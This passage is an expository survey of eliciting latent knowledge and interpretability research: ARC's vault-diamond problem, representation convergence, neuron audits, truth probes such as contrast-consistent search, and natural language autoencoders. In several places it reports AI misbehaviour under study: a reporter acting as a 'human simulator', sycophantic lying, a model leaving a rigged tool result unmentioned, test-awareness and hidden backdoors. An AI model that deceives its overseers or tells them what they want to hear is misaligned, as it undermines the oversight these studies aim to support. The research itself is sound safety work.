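The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up its problem to avoid most of these cases. It describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. The question about the rebuilt diamond has no unambiguous answer, and the model doesn't know the answer about the real diamond once it has stopped tracking it.

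Christiano and colleagues use the term "narrow elicitation" for asking an AI only questions that already mean something to people and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or rule on borderline cases. They think this could be enough for safety, because people who are alive and well can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. If it has become unclear whether people are alive or healthy, anyone can see that something has already gone wrong without needing a precise answer.

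One proposal for borderline objects is to ask why they look the way they do. If someone replaces every piece of a chair with an identical part between 7:05 and 7:06, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would plainly be false to say it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Likewise, a reporter could leave open whether the rebuilt diamond is the original and still report that the diamond didn't just sit on its pedestal.

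The same approach works for a strawberry that an AI assembles from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant. If the AI also made the plant, we can ask where the plant came from, and eventually trace back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

This approach depends on people having a roughly correct account of the ordinary case. Christiano and colleagues consider people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that tracks viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here and wouldn't treat such a case as a serious test of a method.

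Manipulation is a larger gap, because narrow elicitation can't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and no step in between looks wrong. The viewer is fed and unhurt, but few people would call this safe without reservation. The line between persuasion and manipulation also depends on what people value, so the argument from values is stronger here than it is for diamonds.

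Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid drawing that line. Many other advertisements would almost certainly not have made the viewer love paperclips, so the AI could treat the actual outcome as suspicious without knowing how the advertisement worked. But an unusual outcome isn't always bad. If most possible mixtures of air slowly damaged people's thinking, ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour the conditions to which people are adapted. They don't know whether an AI can answer the necessary questions about what would have happened otherwise.

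### How much overlap the problem assumes

Even a narrow question has no answer inside the predictor unless something there corresponds to the diamond. Some commentators have argued that ARC's problem therefore assumes an overlap between the two ontologies, although ARC sets no limit on how alien the predictor can be. They reason that the predictor is supposed to know about the diamond and to predict better because of it, so the diamond must be worth tracking for both people and the predictor. Without this overlap, they say, people would have no natural way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator unless they already knew everything the predictor knows.

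Christiano and colleagues' informal signs of knowledge include a feature of the model's computation that tracks the thing in question, and observable effects that people roughly understand. This means that people and the model overlap in what they track, which is much weaker than sharing a variable, because the feature could be a complicated function of thousands of variables.

The commentators also think elicitation needs a stronger condition, that the diamond is useful to both the model and humans for roughly the same reasons. They compare finding a footballer by following a hidden GPS device with finding him by reading about his life and fixtures online. Both methods give his location, which is enough to answer a question about where he is, so different reasons don't obviously make elicitation impossible. The difference matters when a method fails. If someone moves the device to another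 car, the first method tracks that car instead of the footballer.

A model's variable and a human concept can overlap in some situations and not in others. The predictor that stops following the real diamond is an extreme case, since its variable matches the human concept until the sensors change over and then matches something else. Natural latents are one reason to expect overlap, but only for the observations over which they are defined.

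### Borderline cases in annotation

Linguists often work with categories that have unclear edges, and they usually settle borderline cases with a written guideline. An argument is a phrase that the verb calls for, such as "on the table" in "she put the book on the table". An adjunct adds optional information, such as "on Tuesday" in "she read the book on Tuesday". "With a knife" in "he cut the bread with a knife" is harder to classify, because cutting involves a tool but the sentence is complete without one. PropBank's annotators still have to choose between the two categories. *Vietnamese Semantic Role Labelling* (2017) explains that PropBank has 13 types of adjunct that can go with any verb, in addition to its numbered roles.

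*Predicting the Argumenthood of English Prepositional Phrases* (2018) replaces the judgement with a lookup in VerbNet. A verb and preposition count as an argument construction if VerbNet lists the combination among the verb's sentence patterns, and as an adjunct construction if it doesn't. The paper acknowledges that VerbNet's list is incomplete and that some of the listed phrases aren't strictly arguments. A second version adds the label "unobserved" to avoid calling a combination an adjunct when English speakers would never use it.

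Rules like these can produce a label even when none fits. "Stupidly, he answered" means it was stupid of him to answer, and *Adverbs Revisited* (2025) points out that PropBank has no category for this. An annotator would most likely mark "stupidly" as describing the manner of the answer.

Written rules don't guarantee agreement either. In *Syntactic variation of support verb constructions* (2009), two annotators used the same six guidelines to look for phrases like "take a walk", in which the noun carries most of the meaning. Out of 895 candidates, one accepted 751 and the other 576, so they disagreed on at least 175. Guidelines can also be incomplete. *Automatic semantic role labeling on non-revised syntactic trees of journalistic texts* (2017) describes a Portuguese project whose manual didn't cover every error in the automatically produced sentence trees, so annotators had to interpret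 the uncovered cases freely, which may have added to their disagreements.

When a guideline succeeds, it determines which label goes into the dataset. Two groups with different guidelines will label "with a knife" differently, as would groups using different formalisms, and neither group has to be wrong about English. Researchers can accept a somewhat arbitrary choice because they mainly need consistent labels, so that a probe's score means the same thing each time.

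A developer could write a similar rule for safety, such as one that counts people as safe if their hearts are beating and they are smiling on camera. Annotators might agree almost perfectly, but the rule wouldn't make anyone safer. It could even do harm, because a system that searches for plans labeled "safe" may find ones that satisfy the rule but hurt people. Treebank guidelines don't have this problem, because nobody rewrites English sentences to exploit them.

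Conventions can still settle some questions outside linguistics. An owner and an insurer could agree that a diamond rebuilt from its own atoms counts as the original, and if neither cares about anything further, that settles the question. Developers could also adopt a rule of rejecting every plan for which the reporter answers "ambiguous". The rule would decide what the system does in doubtful cases, but people would still be in danger if the reporter wrongly answered "Yes".

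## How far current models and people divide the world alike

The SmartVault's predictor is imaginary, so its inventors could make its variables as strange as they liked. Real models learn mostly from text people wrote and pictures people took, so their categories could be close to ours. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Some compare activations between models, some try to interpret single units inside a model, and some compare models' answers with people's.

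### Agreement between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption both come from the same scene, so a network that models either one well should also model the scene. If the hypothesis is right, and human concepts follow the structure of the same world, people and models might have similar ontologies.

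A vision model may turn a photograph into 1,000 numbers and a language model may turn its caption into 4,000, and there is no reason for the tenth number to mean the same in both. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each model treats as similar. For each of n captioned photographs, let N_A(i) be the k items nearest to item i in the vision model's activations, and N_B(i) the k nearest in the language model's. The score is

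overlap = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

where the sum runs over all the items. If three of a lighthouse photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also among the ten nearest to its caption, that item scores 0.3. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

Among 78 vision models, those that could do more visual tasks agreed more with each other about which images are most alike. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work for many tasks at once, so general models differ less. They also accept that models with different senses may never agree completely, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

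Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later re-tested this trend in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that some of it comes from the measurements. Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which raises the score expected by chance on any measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so chance alone gives the larger models a higher best score.

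To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the photographs, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 to 0.05/0.55 = 0.09.

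They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, a global measure that uses the similarities between all items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together but not in how close those items are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also say the global trend disappeared, which is a little strong given that a correlation of 0.45 remains.

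The correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that calibrating the best match over layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 models. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the network or at its end, calibration did not reverse the global score's trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

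Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between models collapses on larger sets of images, and Shi and colleagues also traced at least part of that collapse to the size of the set. The ten photographs nearest to a lighthouse may be any coastal scenes in a set of a thousand, but in a set of a million they are probably all lighthouses, and the overlap then depends on whether two models rank the same lighthouses as nearest. The overlap stays close to stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set, which suggests that the local agreement is fairly coarse.

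*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a closer match in how models act on their representations. A tool called the Jacobian lens gives each word a vector, the change to a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. For image classifiers, it uses classes instead of words. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. Rotations preserve distances and angles, so this is a stronger kind of agreement than having neighbours in common. But the lens only provides vectors for words and classes people already had.

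Huh and colleagues cite work in which networks resemble brain activity, but their own measurements and the later ones compare models with other models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on a distinction that no person can describe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about, because two possible contents may occur together in all the data. If two vault predictors both have a variable for "the footage shows a diamond", they will agree perfectly, but comparing them won't reveal that the variable misses hidden thefts.

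### Associations with abstract words

Models agree with one another more than they agree with people on at least one task. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. "Grounding" here means the experiences that give a word its meaning for someone. It is hard to explain for abstract words such as "justice" because they don't refer to anything a person can point at.

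In the first experiment, participants read an abstract noun and listed four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a favourite concert, a feeling of awe, and creativity. Coders sorted the replies into four categories: sensing and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. The replies for "art" might be 50% sensing, 25% emotion and 25% verbal association. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the models' percentages with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. The second experiment asked for five properties and used different words and categories.

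| Task | Best model against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the listing tasks, models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people. A language model coded the replies, but when people recoded those of three models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. The first experiment's nouns were English translations of German ones, which could have lowered the match, though the second experiment gave nearly the same result with other words. The human figures compare groups of people, so they measure how stable the average is, and two individuals would probably agree much less.

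The 0.33 figure comes from what the models wrote in reply to an open request, not from their activations, so it does not measure the share of human concepts that models have. A chatbot may treat such a request as asking for something like a dictionary entry.

The third row of the table supports this reading. Models rated how strongly each noun related to dimensions such as colour, emotion, morality or time. Their ratings came much closer to people's, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues then looked inside two small Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders. For most dimensions they found a feature whose activation correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for some sensory dimensions where the models' own ratings matched people's poorly. Forcing a "social" feature to stay on also made a model list more social properties.

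The models therefore seem to have something like the human categories and can apply them when asked, but they don't use them as people do in free association. This difference matters less for elicitation than the low correlations suggest, because a reporter answers specific questions. But it makes a model's spontaneous descriptions a poor guide to the distinctions the model can make.

### Neurons and sparse features

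Christiano and colleagues worried about messy mismatches partly because people recognised so little of what happened inside the language models of 2021. More recent work on neurons suggests that this worry may have been too pessimistic. A neuron in a language model computes a number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the running total that later layers take as input.

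For years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were the wrong place to look. A famous neuron in an image model fired for cats' faces as well as for the front ends of cars, and the usual explanation was superposition. On this account, a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons represents them with overlapping combinations, so unrelated concepts end up sharing neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate them again. They approximate a list of activations x as

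x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) measures how active feature i is. As Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains, training penalises active features, so most of the dictionary is at zero for any given token.

Sparse autoencoder features seem easier to interpret than neurons, but researchers dispute whether they are the model's own units or products of the autoencoder. Whoever trains the autoencoder has to choose how many features its dictionary contains and how strong the sparsity penalty is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, like probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Anthropic's researchers also noted in a 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread that when two features are active on the same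 prompt, sometimes only one contributes to the model's answer.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can mostly do without such dictionaries. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks the field misread it. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. According to a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

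Whether a neuron has one job depends on how broadly a job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone watching this happen can follow each step, but the resulting category has no ordinary name. Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalization and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on thresholds, such as whether to count weak activations.

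The image models in the essay show a milder mismatch. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. If that is typical, the small model's categories are coarser than ours and the large model's may be finer. Finer categories are easy to translate, as with the Russian words for light and dark blue.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because the description "diamonds" would pick out passages about diamonds even if the neuron also responded to fakes. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its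 strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its effect is simple. Still, "supplies the name John" is a rather different category from "apostle", and someone who labelled the neuron from its inputs alone would probably get it wrong.

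In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One possible reason is that "harmful" corresponds to many narrower variables in the model, which a trained classifier can combine.

Other researchers are sceptical. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how the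 neurons together produce an answer.

The number of neurons involved is a further problem. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the selected parts of their model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The post didn't test whether 90% of neurons have a single function.

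This affects how long a direct translator would have to be. In the earlier invented example, the translator became longer than a human simulator once it used more than 20,000 variables at 50 bits each. A translator for one concept wouldn't need every neuron that helps predict a token, and a regular pattern among them could shorten it further. But the counts show that readable units don't guarantee a short translation.

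Sparse autoencoders could still be a sensible tool for the running total that passes between layers, even if neurons can be read directly. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the running total to be compressed in something like superposition, but not the neurons. The running total has more to store, and having overlapping concepts everywhere would create too much noise.

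### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

Language models share many human concepts, as expected of systems that learn from human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program by DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not already have.

Researchers studying AlphaZero represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse alternatives and looked for directions that separated the two. They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network chose AlphaZero's moves more often after training on example positions. It also had to be novel, meaning that it fitted the activations from AlphaZero's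 games better than those from human games.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated concepts found in AlphaZero's network. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would play and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. However, the study had only four players, some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles, and better moves don't prove that a player has acquired exactly the concept in the network.

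Still, people in the study apparently learned an unfamiliar variable from examples, without a definition or a name, which makes the gap between human and machine concepts look less permanent. But the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded any that a weaker network failed to pick up. Chess players can also test a suggested move by trying it and seeing whether it leads to a better position. A perfectly hidden theft from a vault can't be checked this way, because it looks the same as no theft.

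### The sampling argument

A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet most of the concepts researchers report finding in language models are familiar ones, such as grammar, sentiment, places and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens if the universe has so much room for them.

One explanation for the lack of unfamiliar concepts in published findings is that researchers look for familiar ones. Probes need labels, and other methods start from traits that someone has described in words. Researchers often count even methods that work without labels as successful only when people can name the result. The published findings are therefore a biased sample, and the lack of unfamiliar concepts among them is weak evidence that models have none.

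Trying to explain a random sample of neurons can reveal how many are unfamiliar to people, whereas probing for human concepts can't. Suppose 40% of a model's neurons track something for which people have no concept. One researcher trains probes for 50 human concepts and finds 45 of them. The result would be much the same if no neurons were unfamiliar, so it is no evidence about the 40%. Another researcher draws 100 neurons at random and tries to explain each one. If people always notice when they don't understand a neuron, this researcher should fail to explain about 40, and the chance of failing on four or fewer is less than 1 in 10^16.

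The random audit is much better evidence, but its value depends on how often people put a familiar label on an unfamiliar variable. If 40% of neurons are unfamiliar and people give 95% of those a plausible but wrong label, only 2% of all neurons will appear unexplained, which is within the 2–4% that Cammarata reports.

The argument therefore applies to the studies above to different degrees:

| Evidence | Where the search starts | How far the argument applies |
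|---|---|---|
| Matching vectors from the Jacobian lens | Words and image classes | Fully, since nothing outside the vocabulary could appear |
| Gemma features in Chlapanis and colleagues | Nouns that people had already sorted by category | Fully |
| Neuron outputs in Shone and Dunlap | The model's neurons | Partly, since the lens describes outputs in words |
| Neuron audit by Cammarata | The model's neurons | Partly, since people judge whether a neuron has one job |
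| Neighbour overlap in Gröger and colleagues | Activations, without labels | Little, but it doesn't show whether the shared structure is familiar |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Activations, without human labels | Little at first, but the teachability filter removes concepts that are hard to learn |

The listing experiments are unusual because they used human categories throughout and still found a large difference. Experiments that use human categories can show that a model uses familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, but they can't detect a concept that falls outside all of those categories.

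The best reply to the sampling argument is to test how well labels predict neurons' behavior. If a neuron tracked something quite unlike its label, a simulation based on the label should do badly on new text. The 73% repair in Tigges and colleagues' test is therefore evidence that many labels are at least close. The unrepaired 27% could be due to noise, clumsy wording or a finer distinction that the label misses. Testing a neuron on near misses, such as real diamonds and convincing fakes, would separate these possibilities better than testing it on random text.

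The argument also doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts exist. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts, since models learn mainly from what people write, and their examples of alien concepts are imagined. The neurons that an audit leaves unexplained are an obvious place to look for real ones, and researchers could test each unexplained pole for a consistent effect on the model's behaviour. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, an audit that left 2% unexplained would leave 40,000 poles to test.

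## Reading a model's knowledge from its activations in human terms

A reporter has to turn activations into statements that people understand, because someone can know what each neuron responds to and still not know whether the diamond is safe. Several methods now do something like this for language models. Each method produces an output even when the model has no variable for the concept in question, so users need to know what the output means in that case.

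### Finding truth without labels

A truth probe takes a model's activations for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. A human simulator can fit human labels as well as a direct translator can, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train such a probe without labels.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes/no question has exactly one right answer. The researcher writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both versions through the model. Subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No", removes most of the difference due to the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".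 Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 50% would also achieve that, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also started some prompts with wrongly answered questions. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover what the model had learned even when the model's output was wrong.

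However, nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can bring the loss to zero. For example, compare a perfect truth probe with one that detects whether a question mentions an animal:

| Question | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Animal probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|
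| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are trout mammals? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair of probabilities is certain and adds up to one, so both probes have a loss of zero.

The proof doesn't show that training would find the animal probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on the model's activations. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe for Alice's opinion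 is a small human simulator, and CCS produced this one without any human labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also have trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

CCS also can't leave a question open, because its loss rewards a confident answer to every question. If the model has no variable for what the question asks, the probe can still reach a low loss by giving a firm "yes" or "no" based on something else. It would likewise give a firm answer about the diamond rebuilt from its own atoms.

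### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he counts 37 + 15 = 62 as true and 37 + 15 = 52 as false. Fine-tuning eight original models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

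In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tried it on hard questions with Bob. This resembles the SmartVault, where people can check only the easy cases. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be reading the truth or just the model's answer, as in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. The researchers scored probes on a scale where 0% matches the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers and 100% matches that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

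| Probe | Training data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on yes/no pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The best result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, since the two ends of the scale averaged 0.53 and 0.87. This is encouraging because simple probes mostly learned to read the truth, even though the model's answer would also have fitted their training data. The last row is less encouraging because CCS, which is supposed to work on any unlabelled data, did much worse when its training data included Bob's questions.

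These models probably had variables close to the ones the researchers were looking for. Fine-tuning on Alice's answers rewarded them for working out whether a sum was correct, and even Bob's rule requires the correct sum. The experiments therefore test whether a probe finds the right variable when other variables also fit the labels, but they provide little evidence about models that have no such variable.

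### "True" as the researcher's category

Researchers who train truth probes start from a human category, "true", just as linguists start from "noun" when they study a model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define truth as agreement with the dataset's label, whether the statement is "The city of Paris is in France" or "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses datasets that also label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and that put ethical behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, in the same class. A model need not have a single variable that covers all these cases, even if people are happy to use the same word for them.

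Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked false negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", above true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0). A probe would do this if it detected whether the city and the country belong together, which matches "true" in plain statements and "false" in negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements also worked on negated ones.

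The layer where truth becomes decodable also depends on the kind of statement. It was later for arithmetic and for claims that require counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probes found. A result from one layer and one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general variable for truth.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the concern about negation to Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements, and therefore gives more weight to how probes perform on unfamiliar data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the simpler concern that probes detect only wording, using classifiers trained on the words without activations. These classifiers were close to chance on most truth datasets, so wording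 alone is unlikely to explain the probes' high scores there. One such classifier, trained on plain city statements and tested on negated ones, scored 0.35, where chance is 0.50, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries and the negation reversed every label. A score below chance on negated statements can therefore occur without any representation of truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, usually worked on the other kinds. They did worse on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their AUROC on such lies was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it, so chat training seems to have moved the categories further apart.

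A single probe trained on every kind of truth and lying worked on all of them, so a general direction exists. But when the researchers pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along that direction, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones weakened slightly. Pushing along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it slightly. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a combination of narrower ones that actually affect the model's answers. If so, "true" is a simple function of the model's variables but not one of the categories the model uses. The test contained only factual questions, though, which may have favoured the narrower directions.

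Truth directions can be quite stable across models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged inside 15 models, where it separated true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. But the median detection rate was only 50% at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

Truth probes also require a model that has learned a human language. The researcher supplies the concept of a diamond by writing "The diamond is in the vault", and the probe classifies the model's activations as it processes that sentence. The SmartVault predictor takes in only footage and actions, so it can't process the sentence. Developers could attach a language model to it, but they would then need to connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's variables, which is the original problem.

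### Natural Language Autoencoders

Researchers can avoid choosing a question by having a model describe the activations freely. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations h for one token and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and outputs an estimate R(z) of the original numbers. Training minimises the average of

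‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is zero for always guessing the average activations and one for a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

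This objective uses no human labels, so the verbaliser is not rewarded for agreeing with what people believe. Its texts can also reveal things that the model leaves out of its answers. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of how the model's features affected its answer supported this.

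However, human categories enter before the main training. The objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. So the researchers first trained both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list what a language model would use to predict the next word. Their prompt suggested types of feature such as syntactic constraints, genre and the direction of an argument. This stage alone brought the explained variance to 0.3 or 0.4, and the style of the descriptions persisted afterwards. The verbaliser will therefore probably use the same fluent terms even for a variable that fits none of these types.

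Many of its claims are false. For example, for a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

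The researchers could identify these errors because they had the passage. They had nothing comparable to check claims that the model suspected it was being tested, so they looked at whether such claims became more or less common when they should. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests tended to make the claims less common. This supports using the texts to compare conditions, but it doesn't establish that any particular claim is correct.

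If the model has no variable for a human concept, a good description would not mention the concept. But a direct question already contains the concept, so a fluent system can build a plausible answer around it whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalisers to answer questions about activations, which makes them the closest of these systems to ARC's reporter. Small changes in wording moved their scores by as much as 10% in either direction, and some answers were confidently made up. When a question concerned an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one system gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

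### What the reconstruction misses

The 20% to 40% of variance that the texts fail to capture could come from variables that no English phrase describes, exact details that don't fit into 500 tokens, facts that the verbaliser omitted, or errors by the reconstructor. We can't tell which from the size of the remainder alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour) that a model might be unable to put into words even though other methods can detect it. They saw no sign that this had limited their audits so far.

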